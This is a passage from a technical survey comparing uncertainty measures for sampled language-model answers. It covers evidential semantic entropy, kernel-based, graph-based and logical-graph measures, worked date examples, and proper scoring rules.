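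#### The Jiroušek–Shenoy entropy

Jiroušek and Shenoy (2016), in *Entropy of Belief Functions in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, also hold that total ignorance is more uncertain than an even spread of probability. They keep Dubois and Prade's nonspecificity but measure conflict differently. To measure conflict, they divide the plausibility of each single possibility by the total, so that the values sum to one, and compute the entropy of that distribution.

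Vague answers that cover many days distort the result in the date example. The plausibility is 0.9 for 1 October, 0.5 for each other day of that October, 0.4 for each remaining day of 1998 and 0.1 for each day of 1999. These add up to 186, so 1 October receives $0.9/186$, or about 0.5%, although 40% of the samples give that exact date. The conflict part is 9.22 bits, close to the maximum of 9.51 for two years of days, even though the samples hardly conflict.

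Dezert and Tchamova object to the same step with a smaller example, which assigns a mass of 0.2 to one possibility and 0.8 to a set of two others. The first possibility's belief and plausibility are both 0.2, so its probability should be 0.2, but dividing its plausibility by the total plausibility gives 0.11.

Jiroušek and Shenoy chose the step because it fits Dempster's rule, the theory's method of combining independent pieces of evidence. The main alternative is equal splitting, which divides each mass evenly among the possibilities in its set. In one of their examples, equal splitting makes one possibility 15 times as likely as another. A second, independent piece of identical evidence should raise that ratio to 225, but equal splitting gives only 4.33 after Dempster's rule combines the two. This is a serious objection when combining evidence from sensors or witnesses. It has little force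 for ten samples from one model, because they are not independent evidence about the launch date and counting them does not involve Dempster's rule.

Their measure also lacks subadditivity, the property that uncertainty about two things together is never greater than the sum of the uncertainties about each. In their own counterexample, the uncertainty is 2.35 bits for a pair of variables together, but the separate uncertainties add up to 2.32. Jiroušek and Kratochvíl, in *A tribute to Klir's research on entropy for belief functions*, later compared 24 entropies and found none with every property they wanted. For efficient machine-learning algorithms, they would choose the sum of nonspecificity and the entropy after equal splitting, because it broke their conditions only rarely in random trials. Those trials did not resemble samples of nested answers, so they are not enough to determine which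 measure suits a language model.

### Evidential Semantic Entropy

Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to sampled answers in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. Their method, EVSE, uses equal splitting to account for vague answers and for the possibility that a few samples cover only a small part of what the model could have said. Semantic entropy ignores both problems.

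1. **Sampling.** Draw several answers and compute the probability of each distinct wording, with no correction for length.
2. **Grouping.** Test every pair for entailment and look for cycles, which are chains of entailments that lead back to their starting point. Merge two groups on a cycle, keep only the entailments that both had in common, and repeat until no cycle is left. The remaining one-way entailments record which groups are nested.
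3. **Building the frame.** Find the shortest list of mutually exclusive possibilities on which every group is a set and every more specific group lies strictly inside the vaguer group that it entails. Add one possibility for all other answers.
4. **Assigning mass.** Give each group the total probability of its wordings. Put the probability that is left over, which belongs to wordings that never came up, on the whole frame.
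5. **Scoring.** Split each mass equally among the possibilities in its set, and compute the entropy of the result.

In symbols, with $\theta$ for a possibility and $\Theta$ for the frame,

$$\mathrm{BetP}(\theta) = \sum_{A \ni \theta} \frac{m(A)}{|A|}, \qquad \mathrm{EVSE} = -\sum_{\theta \in \Theta} \mathrm{BetP}(\theta)\,\log_2 \mathrm{BetP}(\theta).$$

The leftover probability is correct only if each wording's probability includes the probability that the model stops there. *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda, 2025) uses a question about the location of St. Peter's Basilica as an example. Suppose the model begins with "vatican" with probability 0.8, then stops with probability 0.6 or adds "city" with probability 0.4. "Vatican" as a complete answer has a probability of 0.48 and "vatican city"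 has 0.32, which leaves 0.2 for everything else. Without the stopping probability, "vatican" would get the full 0.8, which includes the 0.32 that belongs to "vatican city".

#### The Queen Elizabeth example

Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues illustrate the method with five invented answers to the question of whose coronation William Walton's march *Crown Imperial* was written for: "george vi", "george VI", "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and "edward viii". The first two entail each other, so the method merges them. The answer "queen elizabeth ii" entails "queen elizabeth" but not vice versa, so the vaguer answer becomes a set of two possibilities, Elizabeth II and any other Queen Elizabeth. The frame then has five possibilities: George VI, Elizabeth II, any other Queen Elizabeth, Edward VIII and anyone else.

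In the first scenario, George VI has a mass of 0.5, the other three groups have 0.1 each, and 0.2 is left over. In the second, all the sampled answers are half as probable and 0.6 is left over. Equal splitting gives:

| Possibility | 0.2 left over | 0.6 left over |
|---|---|---|
| George VI | 0.540 | 0.370 |
| Elizabeth II | 0.190 | 0.195 |
| Another Queen Elizabeth | 0.090 | 0.145 |
| Edward VIII | 0.140 | 0.170 |
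| Anyone else | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| EVSE | 1.83 bits | 2.20 bits |

In the first scenario, for example, Elizabeth II gets 0.1 from the answer that names her specifically, half of the 0.1 on "queen elizabeth", and a fifth of the leftover 0.2.

Semantic entropy cannot distinguish the scenarios, because rescaling the group totals to sum to one gives 0.625, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.125 in both. The paper reports the entropy as 2, but the formula gives 1.55 bits. This error does not affect the argument, which depends only on the two values being equal.

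### Results on 40 combinations of model and dataset

Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested ten models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on four sets of questions, with five samples per question and 500 questions for each combination. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, using a prompt that asks whether an answer means the same as the reference. EVSE had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 37 of the 40 combinations, tied in one and lost in two. Averaged over the ten models, the scores were:

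| Questions | Semantic entropy | Leftover probability alone | EVSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search queries (Natural Questions) | 0.721 | 0.709 | 0.740 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 0.741 | 0.728 | 0.761 |
| Arithmetic problems (SVAMP) | 0.821 | 0.813 | 0.841 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.814 | 0.774 | 0.829 |
| All | 0.775 | 0.756 | 0.793 |

The average gain over semantic entropy is 1.8 points. That is small next to the roughly ten points that grouping by meaning gained in 2024, but very consistent. The closest competitor, Kernel Language Entropy, which works with degrees of similarity, averaged 0.781. EVSE's lead over it was not statistically significant among instruction-tuned models. The significance test also treats the 40 combinations as independent, although they share four datasets and several of the models are versions of one another. All the models are old by now, and nobody seems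 to have repeated the comparison on current ones.

An ablation compared EVSE with four other ways of scoring the same masses. Three of them, including Yager's formula, mainly measure conflict, and the fourth is Dubois and Prade's nonspecificity. (The paper prints the nonspecificity formula with a minus sign, presumably a misprint, since it would make the vaguest answers look the most certain.) EVSE significantly outperformed each of the four. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues explain that an answer can be wrong because the model's answers conflict or because the model lacks information, so a score that covers both predicts errors better than a score that covers only one.

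### Equal splitting applied to dates

The BSkyB samples are a good test of how EVSE handles vagueness. If we isolate that part of the method by assuming that no probability is left over, EVSE gives the three printed answers a score of 0.65 bits, compared with 0.92 for semantic entropy. This is an improvement, but the score is still above zero even though the answers do not conflict. An even split between "1998" and "1 October 1998" also scores 0.81 bits under EVSE.

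With other proportions, EVSE can do worse than the measure it is meant to improve.

| Ten samples | Semantic entropy | EVSE | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine "1 October 1998", one "1998" | 0.47 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 bits |
| Five of each | 1.00 bits | 0.81 bits | 0 bits |
| One "1 October 1998", nine "1998" | 0.47 bits | 0.99 bits | 0 bits |

The frame here has two possibilities, 1 October and the rest of 1998. Equal splitting divides the mass of "1998" evenly between them, as if a launch on that one day were as likely as a launch sometime in the other 364. In the last row, this gives nearly even probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. EVSE exceeds semantic entropy whenever fewer than a third of such samples give the exact date.

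If all ten samples had been "1998", the score would have been zero, because no more specific answer would have divided the year into parts. A single sample that adds a compatible detail therefore raises the score to 0.99 bits. Ten copies of "at some time" score zero for the same reason. EVSE represents vagueness only when the samples include a more specific answer, so it does not penalise a model that is vague every time.

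The frame also determines the size of the score. For the date example, the method builds four possibilities: 1 October, the rest of October, the rest of 1998, and 1999. Equal splitting gives them probabilities of 0.583, 0.183, 0.133 and 0.1. The entropy is 1.62 bits, only slightly less than the semantic entropy of 1.72 bits. If the frame lists every day of both years, the same samples score 6.33 bits. Neither score is close to the 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the year. The two-dates example scores 1.29 bits on its shortest frame, so EVSE, like strict grouping, ranks the model that is guessing the day as more certain.

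Counting in days would give every possibility the same size, but nonspecificity would then dominate the total, as it did in Lamata and Moral's sum. On the shortest frame, the score depends on which other answers the model gave, so it is hard to compare between questions.

The theory offers less support for equal splitting than the paper suggests. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues take their entropy from a 2006 article by Anne-Laure Jousselme and others, and write that it satisfies a set of reasonable properties. But Klir and Lewis (2008), in *Remarks on "Measuring Ambiguity in the Evidence Theory"*, showed that the article fails to establish the entropy as a measure of total uncertainty, because the proof of one of its main theorems contains an error. A measure can predict wrong answers well without having every formal property, so the experiments are still the better guide to its value.

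### Do the gains come from vagueness?

If EVSE handles vague answers imperfectly, its gains may come mostly from the leftover probability. The Queen Elizabeth example suggests this. If we treat "queen elizabeth" and "queen elizabeth ii" as separate possibilities, the score rises from 1.83 to 1.86 bits in the first scenario and stays at 2.20 in the second. Nearly all of the difference between the scenarios comes from the leftover probability.

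The experiments support this. Answers to the arithmetic problems are numbers, which are rarely vague, yet the gain on those problems was 2.0 points, at least as large as on any other set. The leftover probability alone, with no grouping and no entailment model, came within two points of semantic entropy on average and beat it in 12 of the 40 combinations. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues had already tested it in 2025 with Falcon 40B on trivia questions, and found that it performed about as well as plain entropy over wordings and held up even with a single sample. EVSE is also more robust than other entropy measures when samples are few, which is when unsampled answers should matter most.

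In two of Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues' examples, semantic entropy was zero, but EVSE was higher for the wrong answer than for the right one. Falcon 40B wrongly named Charles Dickens, rather than Wilkie Collins, as the creator of Sergeant Cuff, and correctly gave "albedo" as the astronomical term for reflective ability. The leftover probability was 0.202 for the wrong answer and 0.099 for the right one, giving EVSE scores of 0.47 and 0.28 bits. Each question produced only one group of answers, so vagueness did not cause the difference. In a third example, about the mountain peak farthest from the Earth's centre, 99.8% of the probability was left over and EVSE was 2.58 bits, the entropy of six equally likely possibilities. When the samples cover so little of the probability, the score depends mostly on how many different groups they form.

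The ablation cannot settle the matter, because all of its variants keep the leftover probability. This may have put conflict at an unfair disadvantage. Mass on the whole frame is compatible with every answer, so it lowers conflict in the same way as a very vague sample. In the Queen Elizabeth example, raising the leftover probability from 0.2 to 0.6 should increase uncertainty, but Yager's conflict falls from 0.70 bits to 0.14. So the poor result for conflict in the ablation does not show that conflict among the sampled answers is a poor warning sign. The ablation also left out the sum of conflict and nonspecificity, the obvious rival to a score meant to cover both.

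A better experiment would compare four versions of the method, with and without the leftover probability, and with and without the one-way entailments. It should also use the same probabilities throughout, because EVSE, unlike the usual semantic entropy, leaves out the length correction. If the one-way entailments add nothing on ordinary question sets, the next step would be to test them on questions whose answers often differ in specificity.

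The leftover probability is measured over wordings rather than meanings, so a model that is certain of the date but might write it in a dozen ways leaves a lot of probability unsampled. The effect grows with answer length, so Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues limit their claims to short answers. The method also needs token probabilities. Without them, EVSE is reduced to equal splitting, which can do worse than semantic entropy on dates. Conflict and nonspecificity need only the text of the answers and a way to tell how they are related, which makes them the more practical part of evidence theory for models that return only text.

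## Measures built on degrees of similarity

Evidential Semantic Entropy keeps the one-way entailments that strict grouping discards, but it still treats each entailment as either present or absent. Another family of measures scores how closely each pair of answers is related and computes uncertainty from those scores. "1998" and "1 October 1998" can then count as closer than "1998" and "1999".

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* sorts uncertainty measures by the part of the model's computation they use: updates inside the network, its hidden states, its token probabilities, or the meanings of its answers. Semantic entropy and the graded measures both use meanings. Semantic entropy judges whether two answers mean the same thing, while the graded measures score how similar they are. Both can therefore miss uncertainty when a model's sampled answers agree. In one of the survey's illustrations,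 the samples agree on a wrong answer to a maths question although the model's hidden state indicates uncertainty. A finer scale of similarity would not help, because the answers are alike.

### Kernel Language Entropy

The best-known graded measure comes from Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*. Their preferred version works as follows.

1. Sample ten answers and run an entailment classifier on every pair in both directions.
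2. Give each direction 1 for "entailment", ½ for "neutral" and 0 for "contradiction", and add the two. Equivalent answers get 2, nested answers 1.5, merely compatible answers 1 and conflicting answers 0.
3. Treat these numbers as the strengths of links in a network. Put them in a matrix $W$, put each answer's total in a diagonal matrix $D$, and compute $L = D - W$, the Laplacian of the network.
4. Compute the heat kernel $K = e^{-tL}$. If one unit of heat starts on one answer and flows along the links for a time $t$, the entries of $K$ are the amounts that reach each answer. The default $t$ is 0.3.
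5. Rescale $K$ so that the similarity of each answer to itself is $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of answers.
6. Compute the von Neumann entropy, a quantity from quantum physics:

$$\mathrm{KLE} = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log_2 \lambda_i.$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the rescaled matrix. They are never negative and sum to one, so they can replace probabilities in the entropy formula. If every answer is fully similar to every other, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is zero. If no answer resembles another, all the eigenvalues are $1/N$ and the entropy is at its maximum, which is 3.32 bits for ten answers.

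Semantic entropy is a special case of von Neumann entropy. In this case, the matrix has one block for each group of equivalent answers and zeros elsewhere. If a group has probability $p$ and $m$ members, every entry in its block is $p/m$. Each block then has one nonzero eigenvalue, $p$, so the von Neumann entropy of the matrix equals the semantic entropy.

The table applies the heat kernel with its default setting to several sets of ten samples, assuming that the classifier makes no mistakes.

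| Ten samples | Semantic entropy | Kernel Language Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten "1998" | 0 bits | 0.22 bits |
| Nine "1 October 1998", one "1998" | 0.47 bits | 0.30 bits |
| Five "1998", five "1999" | 1.00 bits | 1.98 bits |
| The date example | 1.72 bits | 1.07 bits |
| The two-dates example | 1.52 bits | 1.71 bits |
| Eight "1998", one "1 October 1998", one "5 March 1998" | 0.92 bits | 0.46 bits |

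The two columns are on different scales, so only the order within a column matters. Kernel Language Entropy ranks the model that is guessing the day as more uncertain than the model in the date example, while strict grouping gets this order wrong. Its score also rises very little when one vague sample appears among nine exact dates. The last row is less reassuring because the score is not far above the score for complete agreement, even though the only two samples that name a day contradict each other.

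Nikitin and colleagues tested the measure on 12 models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, each with five question sets, for 60 combinations in total. The heat kernel had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 72% of them and a higher AUROC than discrete semantic entropy in 77%. For LLaMA 2 70B Chat, its mean AUROC over the five sets was 0.79, compared with 0.70 for semantic entropy. Nearly all of the advantage came from models trained to follow instructions, where the heat kernel did better than semantic entropy in 93% of comparisons, compared with 50% for the other models. They suggest that instruction training makes token probabilities less reliable, which would hurt semantic entropy but not a measure that uses only the text. That can't be the whole explanation, because discrete semantic entropy also uses only the text, and the heat kernel beat it in 90% of the comparisons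 for instruction-trained models.

### A limit on kernels

Ideally, a vague answer would add no uncertainty when it fits the other answers, and two conflicting answers would still count as different. No kernel can do both when the sample contains two conflicting answers and a vague answer that fits each of them.

Let A be "1 October 1998", B "5 March 1998" and V "1998". A and B conflict, so their similarity should be 0. V is compatible with both, so suppose it counts as identical to each, with a similarity of 1. The matrix is

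$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A symmetric matrix $K$ is a valid kernel (positive semidefinite) if $\sum_i\sum_j \alpha_i\alpha_j K_{ij}$ is at least zero for every choice of numbers $\alpha_i$. This is the same as having no negative eigenvalue. For the choice $(1, 1, -1)$, the three diagonal entries contribute 3 and the links between V and the two dates contribute −4, so the sum is −1. The matrix therefore has a negative eigenvalue (about −0.41), and the entropy formula fails because a negative number has no real logarithm.

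The same calculation shows how far a kernel can go. Let $s$ be the similarity between V and each date, and $c$ the similarity between the two dates. The matrix is valid only if

$$s^2 \le \frac{1+c}{2}.$$

A kernel represents each answer as an arrow, and the similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. If the conflicting dates A and B keep a similarity of 0, their arrows are at a right angle. V can then have a similarity of at most 0.71 to each, when its arrow is 45 degrees from both. V can count as identical to both dates only if they count as identical to each other. With $m$ dates that all conflict, the limit falls to $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.5 for four dates.

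A kernel must therefore treat either a vague answer as partly different from the specific answers it fits, or conflicting answers as partly similar. If it computes each similarity from only the two answers being compared, the 0.71 limit applies even when no second date comes up. An even split between "1998" and "1 October 1998" then has an entropy of at least 0.60 bits, although the two answers don't conflict.

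The heat kernel has both faults, even though it depends on the whole network and so could in principle treat V differently once a second date appears. It always gives nested answers a similarity below 1, and it raises the similarity of conflicting answers, because heat flows from "1 October 1998" through "1998" to "5 March 1998". In the two-dates example, the two dates have a similarity of 0.28 although the classifier called them contradictory. With eight vague samples and one of each date, their similarity rises to 0.77, which explains the low score in the last row of the table.

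### Nearest-neighbour entropy

The limit comes from the need for usable eigenvalues, so a measure that avoids eigenvalues can also avoid the limit. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, score $n$ samples by how near each one is to the others:

$$c_i = \sum_{j} e^{f(a_i,\,a_j)/\tau}, \qquad \mathrm{SNNE} = -\frac{\log c_1 + \log c_2 + \dots + \log c_n}{n}.$$

Here $f$ is any measure of similarity between two answers, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest neighbours dominate. The sum $c_i$ is large for an answer with many close neighbours, so the score is low when the answers agree. A second version weights the answers by their token probabilities.

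Nguyen and colleagues prove that the formula gives discrete semantic entropy if $f$ is $\tau\log(1/n)$ for pairs of answers in the same group and minus infinity for all other pairs. If we change their construction so that $f$ is $\tau\log(1/n)$ for every pair that does not conflict, $c_i$ becomes the share of samples compatible with an answer. The formula then becomes Yager's measure of conflict from evidence theory, with the same strengths and problem of dilution. This choice of $f$ uses the pattern of ones and zeros that cannot be a kernel.

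By default, Nguyen and colleagues instead use ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share. It gives "1 October 1998" and "1998" a similarity of 0.5, but "1 October 1998" and "1 October 1999" get 0.67, so two conflicting dates count as more similar than two nested ones. With this default and $\tau = 1$, the date example scores −4.28 bits and the two-dates example −4.29. (The scores are negative because every $c_i$ exceeds one.) The scores are nearly equal, but the model that is guessing the day comes out as slightly more certain. Replacing word overlap with an entailment score of 1 for equivalent, ½ for nested and 0 for conflicting answers puts the examples in the right order, with scores of −4.23 and −4.19 respectively.

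On five sets of questions and six models, the mean AUROC was 0.80 to 0.84, compared with 0.78 to 0.82 for discrete semantic entropy. The gain was four points for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3-mini but only one point for Llama-2-7B, whose answers were about half as long.

These results are hard to apply to dates because of how Nguyen and colleagues graded answers. They counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference reached 50%, so "1 October 1999" is correct when the reference is "1 October 1998". A measure based on word overlap also treats these two dates as similar, so the test can't detect that error. ROUGE-L did better than an entailment score on summaries and translations, the only tasks where they compared the two, but they graded those by textual similarity as well.

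### Graphs with a direction

An entailment from the date to the year but not back is information about direction, and a symmetric similarity averages it away. Da, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation*, keep it. They draw an arrow from each answer to every other, weighted by the probability that the first entails the second, and optionally add the share of words the two have in common. They then divide each answer's weights by their total, which gives the probabilities of a random walk from answer to answer. If $A$ is the matrix of weights and $D$ the diagonal matrix of totals, the score is

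$$U = \sum_k \max(0,\, 1-\lambda_k), \qquad \lambda_k \text{ the eigenvalues of } I - D^{-1}A.$$

With perfect entailment judgements and no word overlap, two equivalent answers score 1, two conflicting answers 2 and a nested pair 1.5, so the measure still counts a difference in specificity as uncertainty even though it uses the direction of entailment. With more samples, the score also depends on which answer is more common. Nine exact dates and one "1998" score 1.9, almost as much as two conflicting answers, while one exact date and nine answers of "1998" score only 1.1. The walk can go from a date to the year but not back, so a single vague sample acts as a separate destination. The date example scores 2.64 and the two-dates example 2.33, when the order should be reversed. Adding word overlap changes the scores to 2.53 and 2.00 but leaves the order wrong. The measure also gives an arrow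 no weight whether the second answer contradicts the first or is merely neutral to it, so a contradiction has no more effect than a neutral pair.

Da and colleagues tested the score mainly in combination with other measures, using three sets of questions and two models, LLaMA 2 13B and GPT-3.5. On conversational questions answered by GPT-3.5, adding the score improved all 11 measures. It raised the AUROC of the weakest from 0.51 to 0.67, but that of the strongest only from 0.677 to 0.681. The directed graph may therefore add little to the better similarity measures.

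They also had Llama 3 rewrite vague answers as full statements before scoring. For a question about how many students became heroes, "Three high" became "Three high school students became heroes". This helps a classifier handle fragments, but it can add detail the model never gave. Rewritten answers should therefore be checked before they are used in a measure that depends on how specific the answers are.

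#### SeSE

*SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) also uses a directed graph. Each arrow has weight $p_e + \tfrac12 p_n$, where $p_e$ and $p_n$ are the probabilities of "entailment" and "neutral". The arrow from "1 October 1998" to "1998" therefore has a weight of about 1, and the arrow back has a weight of about ½. A random walk along these arrows visits vague answers more often than specific ones. With five samples of each of these two answers, it spends 59% of its time on "1998".

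An algorithm then arranges the answers in a tree of groups within groups and looks for the tree with the lowest structural entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{\alpha} \frac{g_\alpha}{\mathrm{vol}(G)} \log_2 \frac{V_\alpha}{V_{\alpha^-}}.$$

The sum covers every group $\alpha$ below the top of the tree, including single answers. $V_\alpha$ is the share of time the walk spends in the group, and $V_{\alpha^-}$ is the same share for the next larger group. $g_\alpha$ is how often the walk enters the group from outside, and $\mathrm{vol}(G)$ is the total weight of arrows leaving and entering all the answers. The idea is that answers with a regular structure are easier to compress, which indicates less uncertainty.

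However, this entropy measures structure, and it can be higher when the answers agree more. With a two-layer tree, ten identical answers have an entropy of 2.88 bits before the division by $\mathrm{vol}(G)$, while a clean split between five "1998" and five "1999" has only 2.32 bits. The division gives the identical answers the lower score, because their total weight is 180 and the split's is only 80. In this case, the lower score for agreement therefore comes from the total similarity among the answers, not from the tree. A nested pair adds 1.5 to the total weight in each direction, compared with 2 for an equivalent pair, but its full effect depends on the rest of the tree.

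The reported results are nonetheless strong. Zhao and colleagues tested two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 3 models on five sets of questions.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Kernel Language Entropy | SeSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The numbers are mean AUROCs. Two layers worked best for some question sets and three for others, so part of the gain may depend on choosing the right number of layers.

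### Logical graphs

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2027), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, come closest to separating vagueness from conflict. They posted the work in July 2026, ahead of a 2027 conference. Their method first groups equivalent answers, then finds the roots, which are the groups that no other sampled group entails. These are the most specific answers. Each root receives its own probability plus that of every vaguer answer it entails, and the method rescales the totals to sum to one. The entropy of the result is the implication graph entropy, IGE. A further factor raises the score if the roots conflict:

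$$\mathrm{LGU} = (1 + \mathrm{InS}) \times \mathrm{IGE},$$

where InS is the share of pairs of roots that conflict.

A nested pair has one root, so its score is zero. In the two-dates example, each date has a total of 0.6 because the 0.2 for "1998" is added to both. Rescaling gives 0.5 each and an IGE of 1 bit, which the conflict doubles to 2 bits. The next table compares this method with the directed graph of Da and colleagues, without word overlap.

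| Ten samples | Directed graph | Logical graph |
|---|---|---|
| Ten "1998" | 1.00 | 0 bits |
| Nine "1 October 1998", one "1998" | 1.90 | 0 bits |
| One "1 October 1998", nine "1998" | 1.10 | 0 bits |
| Five "1998", five "1999" | 2.00 | 2.00 bits |
| The date example | 2.64 | 0.94 bits |
| The two-dates example | 2.33 | 2.00 bits |
| Eight "1998", one "1 October 1998", one "5 March 1998" | 1.22 | 2.00 bits |

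The logical graph orders the date example and the two-dates example correctly, and vague samples do not hide the conflict in the last row. The limit on kernels does not apply to it because "1998" can pass its full weight to both dates without making them similar to each other.

The drawback is that the score no longer depends on how many samples support the detail. Dong and colleagues prove that the score is zero whenever there is a single root. One sample of "1 October 1998" among nine of "1998" therefore scores the same as ten samples of that exact date, so the score would not reveal a detail that the model invented once. They describe a root's total as the evidential support for it, but "1998" is compatible with 1 October without supporting it over any other day of that year. The method measures uncertainty at the finest level that any sample reaches. This suits a user who needs the day,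 but only if several samples name one. A user who needs only the year would get a false alarm from the last row.

Answers that are compatible but not nested still count as uncertainty. An even split between "in 1998" and "on a Thursday" has two roots and scores 1 bit, although both answers are true.

Dong and colleagues tested eight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Among six methods ranked by AUROC, the logical graph had an average rank of 1.54, Kernel Language Entropy 1.63 and semantic entropy 3.08. The logical graph's lead over Kernel Language Entropy is too small to mean much, since the margins of error for single results are around five points, but its lead over semantic entropy is clearer. The largest gain, 7.1 points, was with Falcon-7B-instruct on search queries, and the conflict factor contributed 1.7 of those points.

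If all the answers conflict, the factor doubles the semantic entropy, although they write that the method equals semantic entropy when no answer entails another. Their own results for Qwen3-32B on trivia questions also show the logical graph doing slightly worse than semantic entropy, with an AUROC of 0.862 against 0.866, contrary to their claim that it never does worse.

### Noisy judgements and long answers

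Graded measures can be useful even if they treat some nested pairs imperfectly. Entailment classifiers make mistakes, and a small mistake should change the score only a little. Suppose ten answers all mean the same thing, but the classifier misses one direction of entailment between one of them and the other nine. Strict grouping puts that answer in its own group, which raises the semantic entropy from 0 to 0.47 bits. Kernel Language Entropy rises only from 0.22 to 0.30 bits.

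Logical graphs are more sensitive to classifier errors, because a single false entailment can remove a root. If the classifier wrongly labelled "1 October 1998" as entailing "1999", the date example would have one root and its score would drop from 0.94 bits to zero. Dong and colleagues checked their classifier for consistency and found that entailment chains held 97.0% of the time and contradictions were the same in both directions 92.8% of the time. Consistent judgements can still be wrong, so these checks don't establish the classifier's accuracy.

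The other main argument for using degrees of similarity is that longer answers are less likely to be equivalent, since each extra detail is another way they can differ. For Llama-3.1-8B on reading-comprehension questions, Nguyen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between average answer length and the number of groups. When each of ten sampled answers is in its own group, discrete semantic entropy is always 3.32 bits, so it cannot distinguish between such questions.

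Nikitin and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 70B Chat who introduced uniformitarianism, the principle that the geological processes of today also shaped the Earth in the past. All its answers credited James Hutton, but some added that he was Scottish, or a physician, or wrote in 1785, and others explained the principle. Under strict grouping, only two of the answers were equivalent, and the measured uncertainty was high even though the answer was correct. Kernel Language Entropy, the graded measure, did better because it treats two answers as partly similar when one implies the other or they are merely compatible. It would be 1.87 bits for ten answers that were all neutral to one another, compared with 3.32 bits for ten that all conflicted.

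Answers that differ in how specific they are seem to be common when models write full sentences. Dong and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence" and found one-way entailment between at least two of the samples for 64% of trivia questions and 93% of reading-comprehension questions, averaged over the models. Some of these entailments will be classifier errors, and many will involve details that nobody asked about.

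Answer length may also explain why the experiments gave different results. Nikitin and colleagues, who also asked for full sentences, found that the heat kernel usually beat discrete semantic entropy. Nguyen and colleagues asked for answers as brief as possible and found that the heat kernel did no better than discrete semantic entropy on any of the six models. A graded measure is a sensible choice for sentences with incidental detail, but the gain is doubtful for short dates and places, where a program can work out the exact relation.

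Partial credit is crude for texts of several sentences, because one number for a whole text cannot show which detail is doubtful. Zhao and colleagues therefore adapted SeSE to score single claims. They link a claim to every sampled text that entails it, and claims with few links tend to score as more uncertain. This suits nested answers, because a text that gives the date as 1 October 1998 supports the claim "1998", while a text that gives only the year does not support the claim "1 October". On 7,407 claims about people and other real-world subjects, written by DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.86, one to six points above discrete semantic entropy. However, a text that contradicts a claim and a text that doesn't mention it both lack a link, so the score cannot distinguish a disputed date from one that most of the samples left out.

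## Scoring forecasts when outcomes come in levels

Each graded measure must set how much a nested pair counts relative to a conflicting one, and so far the only basis for that choice has been intuition about examples. People who evaluate weather and epidemic forecasts have a stricter basis. They collect probabilities and, once the outcome is known, score them with a rule that forecasters cannot exploit by misreporting. Sampled answers can also serve as a forecast, with each answer's share of the samples as its probability. Scoring theory then shows which treatments of vague answers are compatible with honest forecasting.

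### Proper scoring rules

All scores here are penalties, so lower is better. One obvious penalty, one minus the probability given to the true answer, rewards exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 0.9 probability that BSkyB launched its digital service in 1998 and a 0.1 probability that it did so in 1999. Reporting those probabilities honestly gives an expected penalty of $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9$, or 0.18. If the same forecaster claims to be certain of 1998, the expected penalty falls to 0.10.

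A scoring rule $S$ is proper if a forecaster with beliefs $q$ can never expect a lower penalty by reporting some other distribution $p$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{i \sim q}\, S(q, i) \le \mathbb{E}_{i \sim q}\, S(p, i).$$

It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play. Two strictly proper rules are in wide use. If $p_j$ is the probability of outcome $j$ and $i$ is the outcome that occurs, they are

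$$\text{Brier} = (1 - p_i)^2 + \sum_{j \ne i} p_j^2, \qquad \text{logarithmic} = -\log_2 p_i.$$

The honest report has an expected penalty of 0.18 under the Brier score, compared with 0.20 for the claim of certainty. Under the logarithmic score, its expected penalty is 0.47 bits, while that of the claim of certainty is infinite because the claim assigns zero probability to 1999.

The 0.47 bits are also the entropy of the forecast. For every scoring rule, Waghmare and Ziegel define an entropy as the penalty forecasters expect if their probabilities are right. For the logarithmic score it is Shannon's entropy, and for the Brier score it is $1 - \sum_j p_j^2$. Choosing a proper score therefore also means choosing an uncertainty measure. Waghmare and Ziegel add that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, so the choice has to suit the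 application.

### The logarithmic score by level

The probability of an exact date is the probability of the year, times that of the month given the year, times that of the day given the month. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log_2 P(\text{day}) = -\log_2 P(\text{year}) - \log_2 P(\text{month} \mid \text{year}) - \log_2 P(\text{day} \mid \text{month}).$$

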